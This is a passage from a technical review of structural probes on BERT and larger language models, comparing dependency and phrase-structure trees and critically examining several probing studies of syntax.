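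Other differences involve nodes that no word expresses. Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, compares "They seemed to annoy him" with "They wanted to annoy him". Their dependency trees have the same shape and labels, but generative syntax, the tradition that includes Minimalism, analyses them differently. In the account that Kennedy adopts, "seemed" takes a tense phrase (TP) as its complement. "Wanted" takes a larger complementizer phrase (CP), which contains a TP with a silent subject, PRO, that refers back to "they". The analyses differ because "wanted" gives "they" a role, as the ones who want something, in addition to being the ones who would annoy him, whereas "seemed" gives "they" no role.

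A dependency tree also leaves out word order. In Kennedy's example, "Do you know who stole the Crown Jewels?" and "Who do you know stole the Crown Jewels?" have identical dependency trees, although only the second presumes that the listener knows who the thief is. This loss matters less for probing because the researcher always has the original sentence.

### When the two kinds of grammar are equivalent

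Despite these losses, linguists have sometimes treated dependency grammar and phrase-structure grammar as equivalent. The classic formal study is Gaifman's *Dependency systems and phrase-structure systems* (1965). Its implications depend on whether "equivalent" means weakly equivalent, where two grammars generate the same sentences, or strongly equivalent, where they also assign corresponding structures to those sentences.

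*Towards an implementable dependency grammar* stresses that the classic results establish weak equivalence with context-free grammars, which concerns only the strings of words they generate. According to *Dependency Grammar and the Parsing of Chinese Sentences*, Gaifman also proved that every dependency grammar has a strongly equivalent phrase-structure grammar, but that the reverse does not hold. Covington's 2001 paper explains that strong equivalence in both directions requires every phrase to have one word as its head and no name apart from that head. Such a grammar can't place a separate VP inside an S when both have "chase" as their head. Strong equivalence in both directions therefore covers only grammars without the stacked phrases that the star loses.

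In the 1994 draft *Dependency Grammars and Context-Free Grammars*, Abney objects that Gaifman's comparison ignores which word is the head, an essential part of a dependency tree. Compared with a phrase-structure tree that marks its heads, a dependency tree omits the order in which a head joins its dependents, and an ordinary phrase-structure tree omits the choice of head. Neither kind of grammar is simply a special case of the other. A program that converts the Penn Treebank to dependencies needs head-finding rules because the treebank's trees don't mark heads.

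Fernández-González and Martins (2015) showed in *Parsing as Reduction* that adding the missing order to dependency trees gives "head-ordered dependency trees", which correspond one to one with constituent trees. In the example, numbering the links to "mice", "daily" and "cats" 1, 2 and 3 would pick out (Cats ((chase mice) daily)). They put the order into the link labels so that ordinary dependency parsers could learn it, and the resulting phrase-structure parsers performed about as well as strong existing ones. For brackets alone, then, the gap between the two formats is quite small, but the distances used to train a structural probe lack this order too.

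### Do the missing phrases exist?

Some linguists argue that dependency trees are right to omit these phrases. Osborne (2018), in *Tests for constituents*, surveyed dozens of texts and concluded that most standard tests support full phrases but offer little support for the smaller groups inside them. His example is "Trees can show syntactic structure". He treats "can" as the head of the sentence, with "trees" and "show" as its dependents. "Show syntactic structure" is then a subtree, and it passes the tests, as in "What trees can do is show syntactic structure". The finite verb phrase, "can show syntactic structure", is not a subtree, and it fails because "What trees do is can show syntactic structure" is ungrammatical.

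Such failures are weaker evidence than they look. "What trees do is" must be followed by an infinitive, which "can" doesn't have, so the sentence would be bad even if the phrase existed. An anonymous reviewer raised a related objection to another of Osborne's tests: English generally doesn't let a sentence's main verb phrase move to the front. Osborne answered that the test still provides no positive evidence for the phrase. He also acknowledged that three widely used tests seem to support smaller phrases, and tried to account for them separately.

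Covington's examples with "one" are evidence for some intermediate phrases, as is the replacement of "chase mice" with "do so". The evidence is stronger for some of the missing phrases than for others, but the 54% figure counts them all equally. That figure measures agreement with the Penn Treebank, so a linguist who rejects finite verb phrases would not consider all of the gap a loss.

### The choice of dependency scheme

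Linguists who use dependency trees also disagree about which word is the head. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) compares two schemes. Universal Dependencies (UD) links content words directly, so in "the dog has chased the cat from the room" the root is "chased", and "room" depends on it. Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) treats some function words as heads, so the root is "has", "chased" depends on it, and "room" depends on "from".

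This choice changes which phrases the tree implies. The table lists the multiword phrases in a Penn-style analysis of the sentence.

| Phrase | Subtree in UD? | Subtree in SUD? |
|---|---|---|
| the whole sentence | yes | yes |
| the dog | yes | yes |
| has chased the cat from the room | no | no |
| chased the cat from the room | no | yes |
| the cat | yes | yes |
| from the room | yes | yes |
| the room | no | yes |

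UD keeps four of the seven phrases and SUD keeps six, so figures like 54% depend on both the dependency scheme and the treebank.

Kulmizev and colleagues trained structural probes on both schemes in 13 languages, using multilingual BERT and a separate ELMo for each language. They combined the distance and depth probes to produce directed trees, and measured the percentage of words given the correct head. The probes scored higher on UD in most languages. With BERT, UD's average lead was 3 points at layer 7 and 4 points when the probe used a learned weighted average of all layers. In Italian and Japanese, the lead was 10 points or more in some layers. SUD tended to score higher in Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish, mainly in BERT's lowest and highest layers.

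The probes thus tended to do better on UD, the scheme that implies fewer phrases. The best predictor of UD's advantage in a language was how much taller the SUD trees were than the UD trees, with a correlation of 0.82. A tree's height is the number of links on the longest path from the root to any word, and it averaged 5.91 for SUD and 4.20 for UD. Differences in average link length did not predict UD's advantage.

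SUD trees are not harder to predict in general. When Kulmizev and colleagues trained full parsers that could also adjust BERT's weights, the parsers found the correct head for 89.9% of words in UD and 89.6% in SUD, not a significant difference. The probe may do better on UD because the models encode links between content words more directly, or only because a linear distance probe fits tall trees poorly. The experiment can't separate these explanations. If the second is right, training the probe on trees with more phrases could lower its score even when the model represents those phrases well.

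## Can distances between words recover phrases if the probe is trained on phrase-structure trees?

A structural probe needs one target number for each pair of words, but that number need not come from a dependency tree. Coenen and colleagues trained a similar matrix to pull together uses of a word in the same sense and push apart uses in different senses. *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) extended the structural probe to phonemes and word meanings as well as syntactic trees. For phrase structure, the target is the number of edges between two words in the phrase-structure tree. Only words have vectors, as before, but the path between two words now runs through phrase nodes, which a dependency tree lacks.

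### Distances in two trees

Two of the trees that fit the dependency star around "chase" are the subject-last tree, (Cats ((chase mice) daily)), where the verb joins its subject last, and the adverb-last tree, ((Cats (chase mice)) daily), where it joins "daily" last. To keep the numbers small, both trees attach each word directly to a phrase node, without a separate node for its part of speech.

In the subject-last tree, the path from "Cats" to "chase" has four edges. It goes up to the sentence node, then down through "chase mice daily" and "chase mice" to "chase".

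| Pair | Dependency tree | Subject-last tree | Adverb-last tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats – chase | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Cats – mice | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Cats – daily | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| chase – mice | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| chase – daily | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| mice – daily | 2 | 3 | 4 |

### The four-point condition

Biologists face a similar problem when they reconstruct evolution. They can measure how much living species differ, but the common ancestors are gone, so they infer the branching points from the distances between living species. The same mathematics applies to words and phrases.

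There are three ways to divide four words into two pairs. For each way, add the distances within the two pairs. The subject-last tree gives:

- Cats–chase and mice–daily: 4 + 3 = 7
- Cats–mice and chase–daily: 4 + 3 = 7
- Cats–daily and chase–mice: 3 + 2 = 5

The four-point condition requires the two largest sums to be equal (*On dissimilarity vectors of (not necessarily positive) weighted trees*, 2010). Distances in a tree always meet this condition. Here "chase" and "mice" are on one side of an inner edge, and "Cats" and "daily" are on the other. Pairing words across the edge crosses it twice, while pairing words on the same side doesn't cross it. The smallest sum therefore identifies the split, and half the difference between it and the other two sums is the length of the inner edge, (7 − 5)/2 = 1.

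Peter Buneman proved the converse in 1971. If every set of four points meets the condition, some tree with positive edge lengths reproduces all the distances. The tree may include hidden nodes, which match none of the points. *A characterization of minimum spanning tree-like metric spaces* (Hayamizu, Endo and Fukumizu, 2015) gives Hendy's result that this tree is unique if every hidden node has at least three edges. Distances between words can therefore determine branching nodes that have no vector. For longer sentences, the splits among every four words together determine the shape of the whole tree, as Roch's lecture notes *Uniqueness of tree representation* (2010) show.

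The new target separates some trees that share a dependency tree. For (((Cats chase) mice) daily), the smallest sum pairs "Cats" with "chase" instead of "mice" with "chase". But the adverb-last and subject-last trees both give sums of 7, 7 and 5, and in both the smallest sum pairs "mice" with "chase". The sums match because the two trees have the same unrooted shape, even though the subject-last tree contains the phrase "chase mice daily" and the adverb-last tree contains "Cats chase mice".

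### Finding the root

The two sets of distances are not identical, so something in them still differs. Roch gives a formula for the length of the edge that ends at a word $x$, using two other words $y$ and $z$ on different branches beyond that edge:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(d(x,y) + d(x,z) - d(y,z)\big)$$

For "Cats" in the subject-last tree, with "chase" and "daily" as the other words, this gives an edge length of (4 + 3 − 3)/2 = 2, while all other edges have length 1. In the adverb-last tree, the edge of length 2 leads to "daily". In both trees, the extra unit comes from the root, which has only two branches and so looks like an ordinary point along an edge.

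If every phrase had at least two branches, the long edge would give the root away. Treebank trees break this rule constantly, because they contain unary nodes, which have a single branch, such as an NP over the one word "cats". Consider this flat tree:

`[S [NP Cats] [X chase mice] daily]`

This tree has the same six distances as the subject-last tree. The extra unit on the edge to "Cats" now comes from the NP, and "chase mice daily" is no longer a constituent. Even with perfect distances, we can't tell which of the two trees is right.

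Word depths can. A depth probe can learn them from phrase-structure trees, just as Hewitt and Manning's learned them from dependency trees. For two words, the sum of their depths counts the path from the root to their lowest common ancestor (LCA), the lowest node above both, twice. The rest of the sum is the distance between the words. So

$$\text{depth}(\text{LCA}_{ij}) = \frac{\text{depth}_i + \text{depth}_j - d_{ij}}{2}$$

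In the subject-last tree, "Cats" has depth 1, "daily" has depth 2, and "chase" and "mice" each have depth 3. The LCA of "chase" and "mice" is at depth (3 + 3 − 2)/2 = 2, and the LCA of either word and "daily" is at depth 1. The LCA of "Cats" and any other word is the root, at depth 0. In the flat tree, "chase" has depth 2 and "daily" has depth 1, so their LCA is at depth (2 + 1 − 3)/2 = 0, and the recovered tree correctly lacks the phrase "chase mice daily".

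The tree can be rebuilt by joining the two words with the deepest LCA, treating them as one unit, and repeating. *Tree-metric theorem* (Roch, 2010) proves that an equivalent procedure works when the distances are exact. In our example, the procedure joins "chase" and "mice", then adds "daily", then "Cats". If several joins happen at the same node, the branches belong to one flat phrase. A real probe's outputs would meet none of these conditions exactly, so its user would also need a tolerance for deciding when two depths count as equal.

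### Why the minimum spanning tree no longer works

Hewitt and Manning built their trees by linking words directly into a minimum spanning tree. With the subject-last distances, this procedure first links "chase" and "mice", at distance 2. "Cats" is 3 away from "daily" and 4 away from the other words, so every minimum spanning tree links "Cats" to "daily". None of these trees is the dependency tree, in which "Cats" attaches to "chase".

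The tree that the procedure builds also has no phrase nodes, because all its nodes are words. The order in which the procedure adds the links shows that "chase" and "mice" belong together. But the links that attach "daily" and "Cats" both have a distance of 3, so the order doesn't show that "daily" joins first.

Hayamizu and colleagues use a second test, the fourth-point condition, to identify what is missing. For any three points in a tree, the paths between them meet at one node, and the distances from the three points to that node add up to half the sum of the distances between them. A minimum spanning tree reproduces all the distances only if the data satisfy the four-point condition and this meeting node is always one of the given points. In the dependency tree, "Cats", "mice" and "daily" are each 2 apart, and their meeting node is the word "chase", since 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. In the subject-last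 tree, the distances from "chase", "mice" and "daily" to their meeting node must add up to (2 + 3 + 3)/2 = 4. The smallest total for any word is 5, but the phrase node "chase mice" gives 4, with distances of 1, 1 and 2.

The three words of a flat verb phrase are all 2 apart. Hayamizu and Fukumizu (2015), in *On minimum spanning tree-like metric spaces*, note that equal distances like these become tree-like only with an extra node, which here is the VP. A researcher who changes the probe's target therefore has to change the decoder too, or even a probe that has learned the distances perfectly will produce the wrong tree.

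### How word vectors can hold the hidden nodes

The proof by Coenen and colleagues that squared distances can match any tree makes no distinction between words and phrases. With the root at the origin and a perpendicular step of length 1 for each edge, as before, the position of a node is the sum of the steps that lead to it from the root. Call the step to "chase mice daily" $p$ and the next step, to "chase mice", $q$. Each word then has one last step of its own:

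- Cats = $a$
- daily = $p + d$
- chase = $p + q + b$
- mice = $p + q + c$

"Chase" and "mice" differ only in their last steps, so their squared distance is 2. "Cats" and "chase" share no steps, so theirs is 4. All six distances are correct, although nothing occupies the positions of the phrase nodes, $p$ and $p + q$. The squared length of each vector is the word's depth. The dot product of two vectors here counts their shared steps, so it equals the depth of their LCA. The LCA formula above is the standard identity that expresses a dot product in terms of lengths and distances.

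In this idealised layout, a phrase is a component shared by the vectors of all its words. A model without separate phrase vectors could represent phrases this way, but the proof shows only that such a layout is possible. Coenen and colleagues add that the directions need not be exactly perpendicular. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so a tree can be laid out by taking a random step from each node to each of its children. This requires more coordination for phrase structure than for dependency structure. A parent phrase has no vector to step from, so the vectors of all its words must include the same random step.

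### What the distances leave out

Relabelling every NP as a VP would not change any distance or depth. This kind of probe can therefore recover only the brackets. Predicting the categories requires something else, such as a classifier on pairs of words.

Unary nodes show up only as extra length. If a VP is the only child of an S, the path above the VP's words is one unit longer than it would otherwise be. Exact distances and depths would show that the path contains an extra node, but not that node's label. With real hidden states, even the number of nodes is doubtful, because the average squared length of a dependency link in BERT-large varied about twofold between relations, and variation of that size could easily hide the difference between one edge and two.

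### A distance probe trained on phrase-structure trees

Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021), in *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*, trained a distance probe on the phrase-structure trees of the Penn Treebank, using hidden states from BERT-base. Its matrix had 100 rows, and any number above about 64 gave the same results, much as Hewitt and Manning had found for dependencies. They also changed the loss. If $\lambda_{ij}$ is the predicted squared distance and $y_{ij}$ the true one, the loss for a pair is, up to a constant,

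$$\lambda_{ij} - y_{ij} \log \lambda_{ij}$$

The loss is smallest when the predicted and true distances are equal. It treats the prediction as the mean of a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts, so the probe assigns a probability to each true distance.

The probe was a secondary part of a study of word order, which mostly measured directly how far BERT's hidden states move when words change places. After each change, Alleman and colleagues put the output vectors back in the original order to compare each word with itself. They standardised each coordinate and took the root mean square difference as the distortion. A value near 1.41, the square root of 2, would mean that the new vectors were no more similar to the old ones than random vectors would be.

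One experiment compared swapping two phrases with swapping two stretches of words of the same lengths that cut across phrase boundaries. Swapping whole phrases distorted the word vectors less, even for words that stayed in place. Swapping verb phrases distorted the vectors more than swapping noun phrases, and in the middle layers a strong difference remained after a correction for length.

Another experiment swapped two adjacent words, so the change in position was constant and only the distance between the words in the phrase-structure tree varied. For each unit of distance beyond 2, the swap breaks one more phrase boundary. In the subject-last tree, swapping "chase" and "mice" breaks none, swapping "mice" and "daily" breaks one, and swapping "Cats" and "chase" breaks two. Distortion increased with tree distance, and more strongly in deeper layers.

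Words in the same phrase tend to occur together more often, which could explain the effect without any syntax. Alleman and colleagues therefore controlled for how often each pair co-occurs relative to chance. In BERT's top layer, the association between distortion and crossing a phrase boundary shrank by about a quarter. It remained highly significant from the second layer up, but not in the input vectors or the first layer. Four other models, RoBERTa, ALBERT, DistilBERT and XLNet, gave similar results for swaps of neighbouring words. In untrained versions, distortion was the same in every layer and for every kind of swap. Changes in attention accounted for a substantial part, but not all, of the link between distortion and tree distance.

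These results are good evidence that BERT is sensitive to something correlated with phrase boundaries, but weaker evidence that it is sensitive to phrase structure in particular. Alleman and colleagues sorted the swaps only by phrase-structure distance, and words that are close in a phrase-structure tree are usually close in a dependency tree, and vice versa. Swapping subjects with adjacent verbs would be a useful test. "Cats" and "chase" are 1 apart in the dependency tree and 4 apart in the subject-last tree, so the two accounts predict different amounts of distortion.

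Finally, for 600 test sentences, Alleman and colleagues measured how much less probability the distance probe assigned to the original tree distances after they swapped two neighbouring words. They measured the equivalent loss for two classifiers, one for parts of speech and one for the category of the node two levels above each word. The part-of-speech classifier's losses were only weakly related to distortion. The category classifier's losses rose with distortion, but only when the swap crossed a phrase boundary. The distance probe's losses rose with distortion for all swaps, and rose more steeply when the swapped words were farther apart in the tree.

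So the disturbance affects the part of the vectors from which the probe reads phrase-structure distances. But a swap can also change the correct tree, and the probe is still scored against the original one. More importantly for the question of brackets, Alleman and colleagues report the probe's results only as a loss of fit. They give no bracketing score for intact sentences, so there is no score to compare with the UUAS of a dependency-trained probe.

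### Distances between neighbouring words

A sentence of 20 words has 190 pairs, far more than a tree needs. Phrases are unbroken stretches of words, so it is enough to know how strongly each gap between neighbours divides the sentence. In 2008, Brian Roark and Kristy Hollingshead conjectured that one number per word, based on the LCA of that word and the previous one, is sufficient. Niu, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Using Roark-Hollingshead Distance to Probe BERT's Syntactic Competence*, proved it for binary trees without unary phrase nodes. They define the distance between word $t_{i-1}$ and word $t_i$ as

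$$d_i = \frac{h(t_{i-1}, t_i) - 2}{h(r) - 1}$$

Here $h(t_{i-1}, t_i)$ is the height of the LCA and $h(r)$ that of the root, with words at height 1 and parts of speech at height 2. The distances at the three gaps are 3/4, 1/4 and 2/4 in the subject-last tree, and 2/4, 1/4 and 3/4 in the adverb-last tree. Splitting the sentence at the largest distance, then each part in the same way, rebuilds either tree. Separate depths are unnecessary because a higher LCA is by definition closer to the root.

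Niu and colleagues gave these distances to their probe as an input, alongside the BERT vectors, instead of predicting them from hidden states. The probe was a recurrent neural network that took a sentence and output its Penn Treebank tree as a string of brackets and labels. They added and removed inputs to test what BERT contributes, and compared BERT with word2vec, an older method that gives a word the same vector in every sentence.

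| Input to the probe | Output is a valid tree (%) | All brackets correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| word2vec | 11.9 | 4.8 |
| Parts of speech | 16.2 | 6.3 |
| Distances | 14.7 | 7.7 |
| Distances and parts of speech | 16.5 | 8.0 |
| BERT and distances | 17.7 | 8.2 |
| BERT, distances and parts of speech | 18.1 | 5.5 |
| word2vec, distances and parts of speech | 20.9 | 8.0 |

Niu and colleagues conclude that BERT contains important syntactic information, but not enough to reproduce phrase structure in full. The table doesn't support the second claim. Their own proof shows that the distances alone determine every bracket, yet the probe got all the brackets right in only 7.7% of sentences when given the distances. Because the probe fails even with complete information, its failures with BERT can't show that BERT's information is incomplete. The table gives mixed support for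 the first claim. Adding BERT to the distances and parts of speech produced slightly more valid trees but fewer fully correct ones, and word2vec alone got all the brackets right more often than BERT alone.

Niu and colleagues also trained the probe with all three inputs and then replaced one of them with random noise. The share of sentences with all brackets correct fell from 6.8% to 2.6% when noise replaced the distances, and to 0.5% when it replaced the BERT vectors. The probe therefore relied more on the BERT vectors than on the distances, even though the distances fully encode the answer. The researchers suggest that this is because BERT's vectors are so much larger.

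Their paper is more convincing about baselines. They re-examined perturbed masking, a 2020 method that extracts trees from BERT without training a probe. It masks one word, then also masks a second, and measures how much the representation at the first position changes. Words that strongly affect each other should belong to the same phrase, so an algorithm repeatedly splits the sentence in ways that keep such words together. On a standard Penn Treebank test section, the resulting brackets had an F1 of 42.1. A rule that ignores the words and always branches right still scored 39.8, because English phrases tend to grow in that direction. The extracted trees were also more similar to the right-branching trees, with an F1 of 56.1, than to the treebank.

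A control again shows the limits of the procedure. When Niu and colleagues gave the algorithm the true Roark–Hollingshead distances instead of BERT's vectors, it reached only 50.1, and with random vectors it scored 29.7. They also correlated the effects between neighbouring words with the true distances. The correlation should have been strongly negative, because neighbours that affect each other a lot should have a low common ancestor, but it was weakly positive, averaging between 0.15 and 0.30.

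### Sensitivity to word choice

A probe could also fit distances well on ordinary text but fail when the words change. La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, tested this for dependency distances and state that their method extends to phrase-structure trees. They replaced up to three words per sentence with synonyms from a dictionary database, chosen to change the syntax as little as possible, and recorded the worst result of several attempts. With two words replaced, UUAS fell by 0.16 to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the BERT layer, and with three it fell by more than half.

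This looks much worse than the small losses on nonsense sentences made of real words, but the designs differ greatly. Searching for the worst case exaggerates the typical loss. The main probes were also three-layer networks with around 10 million parameters, and with them the static embeddings GloVe and word2vec scored only slightly below BERT and RoBERTa. That suggests that the probes learned much of the task themselves, so some of the fragility may come from the probes rather than the language models.

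La Malfa and colleagues found that the rank correlation between predicted and true distances hardly changed when UUAS collapsed, and they give an example in which two clearly different trees have a correlation of 0.65. A phrase-structure probe could likewise have a high distance correlation and still get many brackets wrong, so testing such a probe requires a bracketing score.

### Larger and newer models

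In models that read only from left to right, a word's hidden state cannot reflect later words, but later words can change the phrase-structure distance between earlier ones. Dependency distances largely avoid this problem. For example, "Cats" and "chase" have the same hidden states in "Cats chase mice" and "Cats chase mice daily", so any probe must predict the same distance between them in both sentences. Their dependency distance is 1 in both, but their phrase-structure distance rises from 3 in (Cats (chase mice)) to 4 in (Cats ((chase mice) daily)), because "daily" adds a node above "chase mice". The Penn Treebank's flat verb phrases avoid this particular case, but a prepositional phrase after a noun can have the same effect. Low scores on such a model would therefore be partly due to words it had not yet read, and a fair test would compare them with the best score possible from the words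 read so far.

Recent distance probes on larger models, such as those of Diego-Simón and colleagues, are still trained on dependency trees. Vigneaux and colleagues also used dependency trees, although phrase-structure trees were available for the same Penn Treebank sentences. Even *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026), which aims to test a Minimalist account of phrase structure, trains its probe on dependency distances and then looks for effects of phrases in the predicted distances.

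## Do probes trained on dependencies respond to phrase structure anyway?

Training a probe on dependency distances doesn't teach it to register phrase nodes, because those distances don't depend on them. Three recent studies test whether it responds to phrase structure anyway. They compare the probe's predictions across sentences in which the dependency-tree distance between two words is the same but the phrase-structure distance differs. If the predictions differ, the training target can't explain the difference, so it must come from something else in the hidden states.

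A probe only approximates its target distances, so almost any change of wording will shift its predictions a little, even if the probe isn't responding to phrase structure. The evidence for phrase structure depends on whether the predictions differ in the direction it would imply, and on whether a simpler explanation would imply the same direction.

The design has some advantages. Kennedy argues that a probe trained on phrase-structure trees might learn them from its training data, whereas a dependency-trained probe never sees them. The researcher also doesn't have to annotate silent nodes or commit the probe to one side of a dispute between syntacticians.

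### Clauses of different sizes

All three studies use verbs that take another clause as their complement. In generative syntax these clauses come in several sizes, each of which contains the one before:

- A **vP** contains the verb, its object and the subject that performs the action.
- A **TP** (tense phrase) adds tense, or the "to" of an infinitive.
- A **CP** (complementizer phrase) adds a position for a word such as "that", which may be silent.

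Two of the studies use questions of this kind:

- "What did she see him eat?" (vP)
- "What did she expect him to eat?" (TP)
- "What did she think he ate?" (CP)

In each question, "what" starts as the object of the lower verb and moves to the front. Minimalism holds that it moves in stages. The vP and the CP are phases, stretches of structure that the grammar completes and then closes off. After that, only material at the edge of the phase can take part in further steps, so "what" has to stop at each edge on its way to the front.

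### Questions about what someone ate

Kennedy tested such questions on BERT-large, using the probe that Hewitt and Manning had trained on layer 16. Kennedy focused on "what" and the lowest verb, which are always one link apart in the dependency tree but about 11, 13 and 15 edges apart in Kennedy's generative trees for the three questions. Two further question types add another clause, as in "What did you expect her to want him to eat?" and "What did you believe she suspected he ate?" Kennedy generated 18,252 questions and varied the number of words between "what" and the verb, mostly by lengthening the subjects.

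Kennedy kept only the questions for which the probe's minimum spanning tree linked "what" to the lowest verb, which left 4,034 questions, or 22%. Kennedy then fitted a regression that used clause type, the number of words in between, and the interaction of the two to predict the probe's distance. The vP questions were the reference category.

Kennedy describes the distances for single TPs and double CPs as significantly longer than those for vPs. Yet the main coefficients for these two types are negative, at −0.17 and −0.15. The interaction has to supply the lengthening. For a single TP with $n$ words in between, the predicted difference from a vP is

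$$-0.169 + 0.0239\,n$$

This is negative up to seven words and positive from eight, so in short questions like the examples above the TP distance is slightly shorter than the vP distance. The calculation assumes that $n$ is the raw number of words, but Kennedy doesn't say whether the regression first subtracted the average length from $n$. If it did, TP questions would have shorter distances than vP questions at average length, which would contradict the text outright.

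On the same assumption, the coefficients give these differences from the vP questions:

| Lower clause | Edges between "what" and the verb | Questions kept | Difference at 8 words | Difference at 10 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vP | about 11 | 1,015 | – | – |
| TP | about 13 | 904 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| CP | about 15 | 1,256 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| TP inside TP | about 18 | 268 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| CP inside CP | about 22 | 591 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

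The differences in distance don't follow the number of edges. A double TP has more edges than a single CP, but its distance is much closer to that of a vP. Only the distinction between finite clauses ("he ate") and non-finite ones ("him eat", "him to eat") is clear. The estimate for double TPs comes from few sentences, and its coefficients are not significant, so the ordering could change with more data.

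Kennedy considers whether the probe detects only finiteness, and gives two replies. First, generative syntax explains why "what" should be farther from its verb in a finite clause, while no theory of dependency grammar does. Second, TPs and vPs differ significantly even though both are non-finite. But this difference changes sign at around seven words, so it is weak evidence. The greater distance in finite clauses could also have a simpler cause, since the verb is "ate" in the finite questions and "eat" in the others.

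The verbs in Kennedy's TP questions, "require", "allow" and "want", add to the doubt. Other linguists class "allow" and "want" as control verbs, and Kennedy's other study assigns control verbs a CP. On that analysis, many of the TP questions contain a CP, yet their distances resemble those of the vP questions.

Kennedy discarded 78% of the data because there is little point in comparing distances from a wrong parse. The share of sentences kept ranged from 13% for double TPs to 32% for single TPs. A spanning tree tends to link two words only when their distance is small compared with the alternatives, so the filter removes long distances, and it removes more of them from some sentence types than from others. The filter is sensible, but running the same regression on all the questions would be a useful check.

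### "They seemed to annoy him" and "They wanted to annoy him"

Kennedy's other study avoids several of these problems. It compares raising verbs such as "seemed", which take a TP, with control verbs such as "wanted", which take a CP with a silent subject. The paired sentences differ in only one word, both complements are nonfinite, and the words are in the same positions. Kennedy combined six verbs of each kind with various subjects, embedded verbs and objects to make 33,120 sentences. The probes, trained on the Penn Treebank, covered two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5. The largest of these eight models has about 1.5 billion parameters.

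In the generative trees, the extra CP lies between the subject and everything in the lower clause, so it should lengthen the distance from "they" to each of "to", "annoy" and "him". It should not lengthen the distance between "annoy" and "him", which serves as a baseline.

| Pair | Dependency distance | After control verbs | After raising verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| they – annoy | 2 | 2.04 | 1.82 |
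| they – to | 3 | 2.86 | 2.74 |
| they – him | 3 | 2.98 | 2.76 |
| annoy – him | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The first three differences are statistically significant, and the baseline shows none. When the eight models are tested separately, the difference for "they" and "annoy" is significant in seven and marginal in GPT-2 medium.

Discarded misparses are a much smaller concern here. Kennedy again dropped word pairs whose links the probe got wrong, but kept 96% of the "they – annoy" pairs after control verbs and 94% after raising verbs. If the dropped control pairs were typical, the dropped raising pairs would need an average distance of about 5.7 to close the gap, though the correct distance is 2.

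The result for "to" is harder to explain. The effect is about half the size of the effect for "annoy", although the CP sits above both words and the effects should be equally large. Among individual models, it is significant only in RoBERTa-large and the larger Qwen model. Kennedy suggests that models may encode structure differently in a word that has almost no meaning. That is possible, but it means that the effect depends more on whether a word has content than on its position in the tree.

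Verb meaning is the main rival explanation. "Wanted" describes the subject's state of mind, while "seemed", "tended" and "happened" convey little about the subject and work almost like auxiliaries. Models could learn this difference from the words that appear around each verb. Kennedy replies that nobody can fully separate syntax from semantics, and that the generative analysis already includes the extra role "wanted" gives its subject. Either way, Kennedy argues, the models encode something deeper than the dependency tree. This defends the general claim but gives up the specific one about a CP node, because the subject's extra role is a relation between two words and doesn't require that node.

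Dependency grammar can express part of the contrast. The guidelines in GUCorpling's *stanford dependencies* attach the subject of a raising verb directly to the lower verb, because "I happen to own a boat" means that I own a boat, not that I happen. Under that rule, "they" is one link from "annoy" in the sentence with "seemed" and two links away in the sentence with "wanted". Kennedy's probes learned from trees without this rule, but BERT's hidden states may still reflect the connection in meaning that motivates it. If they do, a slightly shorter distance after "seemed" would show that the model connects "they" with "annoy" more directly, not that the clause is smaller.

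### Subjects and verbs in thirteen larger models

In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Yuanhao Chen and Peter Chin of Dartmouth College returned to the "what did she" questions with newer models and a different prediction. They tested 13 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and trained a structural probe for every layer on the English Web Treebank. They then applied the probes to 1,000 sets of three questions, without excluding any. Each set had one question with a bare clause ("see him eat"), one with an infinitival clause ("expect him to eat") and one with a finite clause ("think he ate").

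They measured two distances and compared each with its value in bare questions. The distance between "what" and the lower subject ("him" or "he") was longer in finite questions in all 13 models, typically by 0.10 to 0.50. It was also slightly longer in infinitival questions in most models. They expected this order because, by their count, "what" crosses one phase boundary in bare questions, two in infinitival ones and three in finite ones.

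More surprisingly, the distance between the lower subject and its verb was 0.08 to 0.31 longer in the infinitival clause, and 0.10 to 0.29 shorter in the finite clause, than the distance for "him – eat" in the bare clause. Both effects appeared at most layers in every model. The distance was shorter in the finite clause for all 20 lower verbs in 11 models and for at least 18 of them in the other two, so a few familiar word pairs can't explain the shortening.

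Chen and Chin argue that neither word distance nor the amount of structure explains the whole pattern. Word distance can account for the infinitival effect, since "to" separates the two words, but not for the finite one, since "he" and "ate" are adjacent, just as "him" and "eat" are. More structure doesn't mean more probe distance either, because the finite clause has the most structure but the shortest distance.

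Their explanation is phase-internal cohesion, the hypothesis that a model represents words inside the same completed phase as closer together. In the bare clause, which they analyse as having no vP, no phase boundary separates the subject from the verb. In the infinitival clause, the verb is inside a vP and the subject is above it, so the boundary increases the distance between them. The finite clause has the same boundary, but it also has a CP that contains both words, and the CP reduces the distance by more than the vP boundary increases it.

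The authors acknowledge that cohesion is an added assumption, since phase theory restricts what the grammar can do and doesn't describe vectors. They motivate it with the view that grammar computes agreement and case within phases, and with eye-tracking evidence that human readers integrate material at the end of a clause. But phase theory doesn't specify whether the CP's pull should be stronger than the vP's push, so the account could have explained a longer, shorter or unchanged finite distance.

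To control for verb meaning, Chen and Chin used "expect" in both conditions: "What did she expect he ate?" and "What did she expect him to eat?" The infinitival distance between subject and verb was again longer than the finite one in all 13 models, by 0.19 to 0.39. This is a good control for the verb, but it reproduces only the ordering. In four of the models, the finite distance was longer than the distance in the bare clause, not shorter, so the change of sign that the paper treats as its main finding did not appear in every model.

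### Are the dependency distances really equal?

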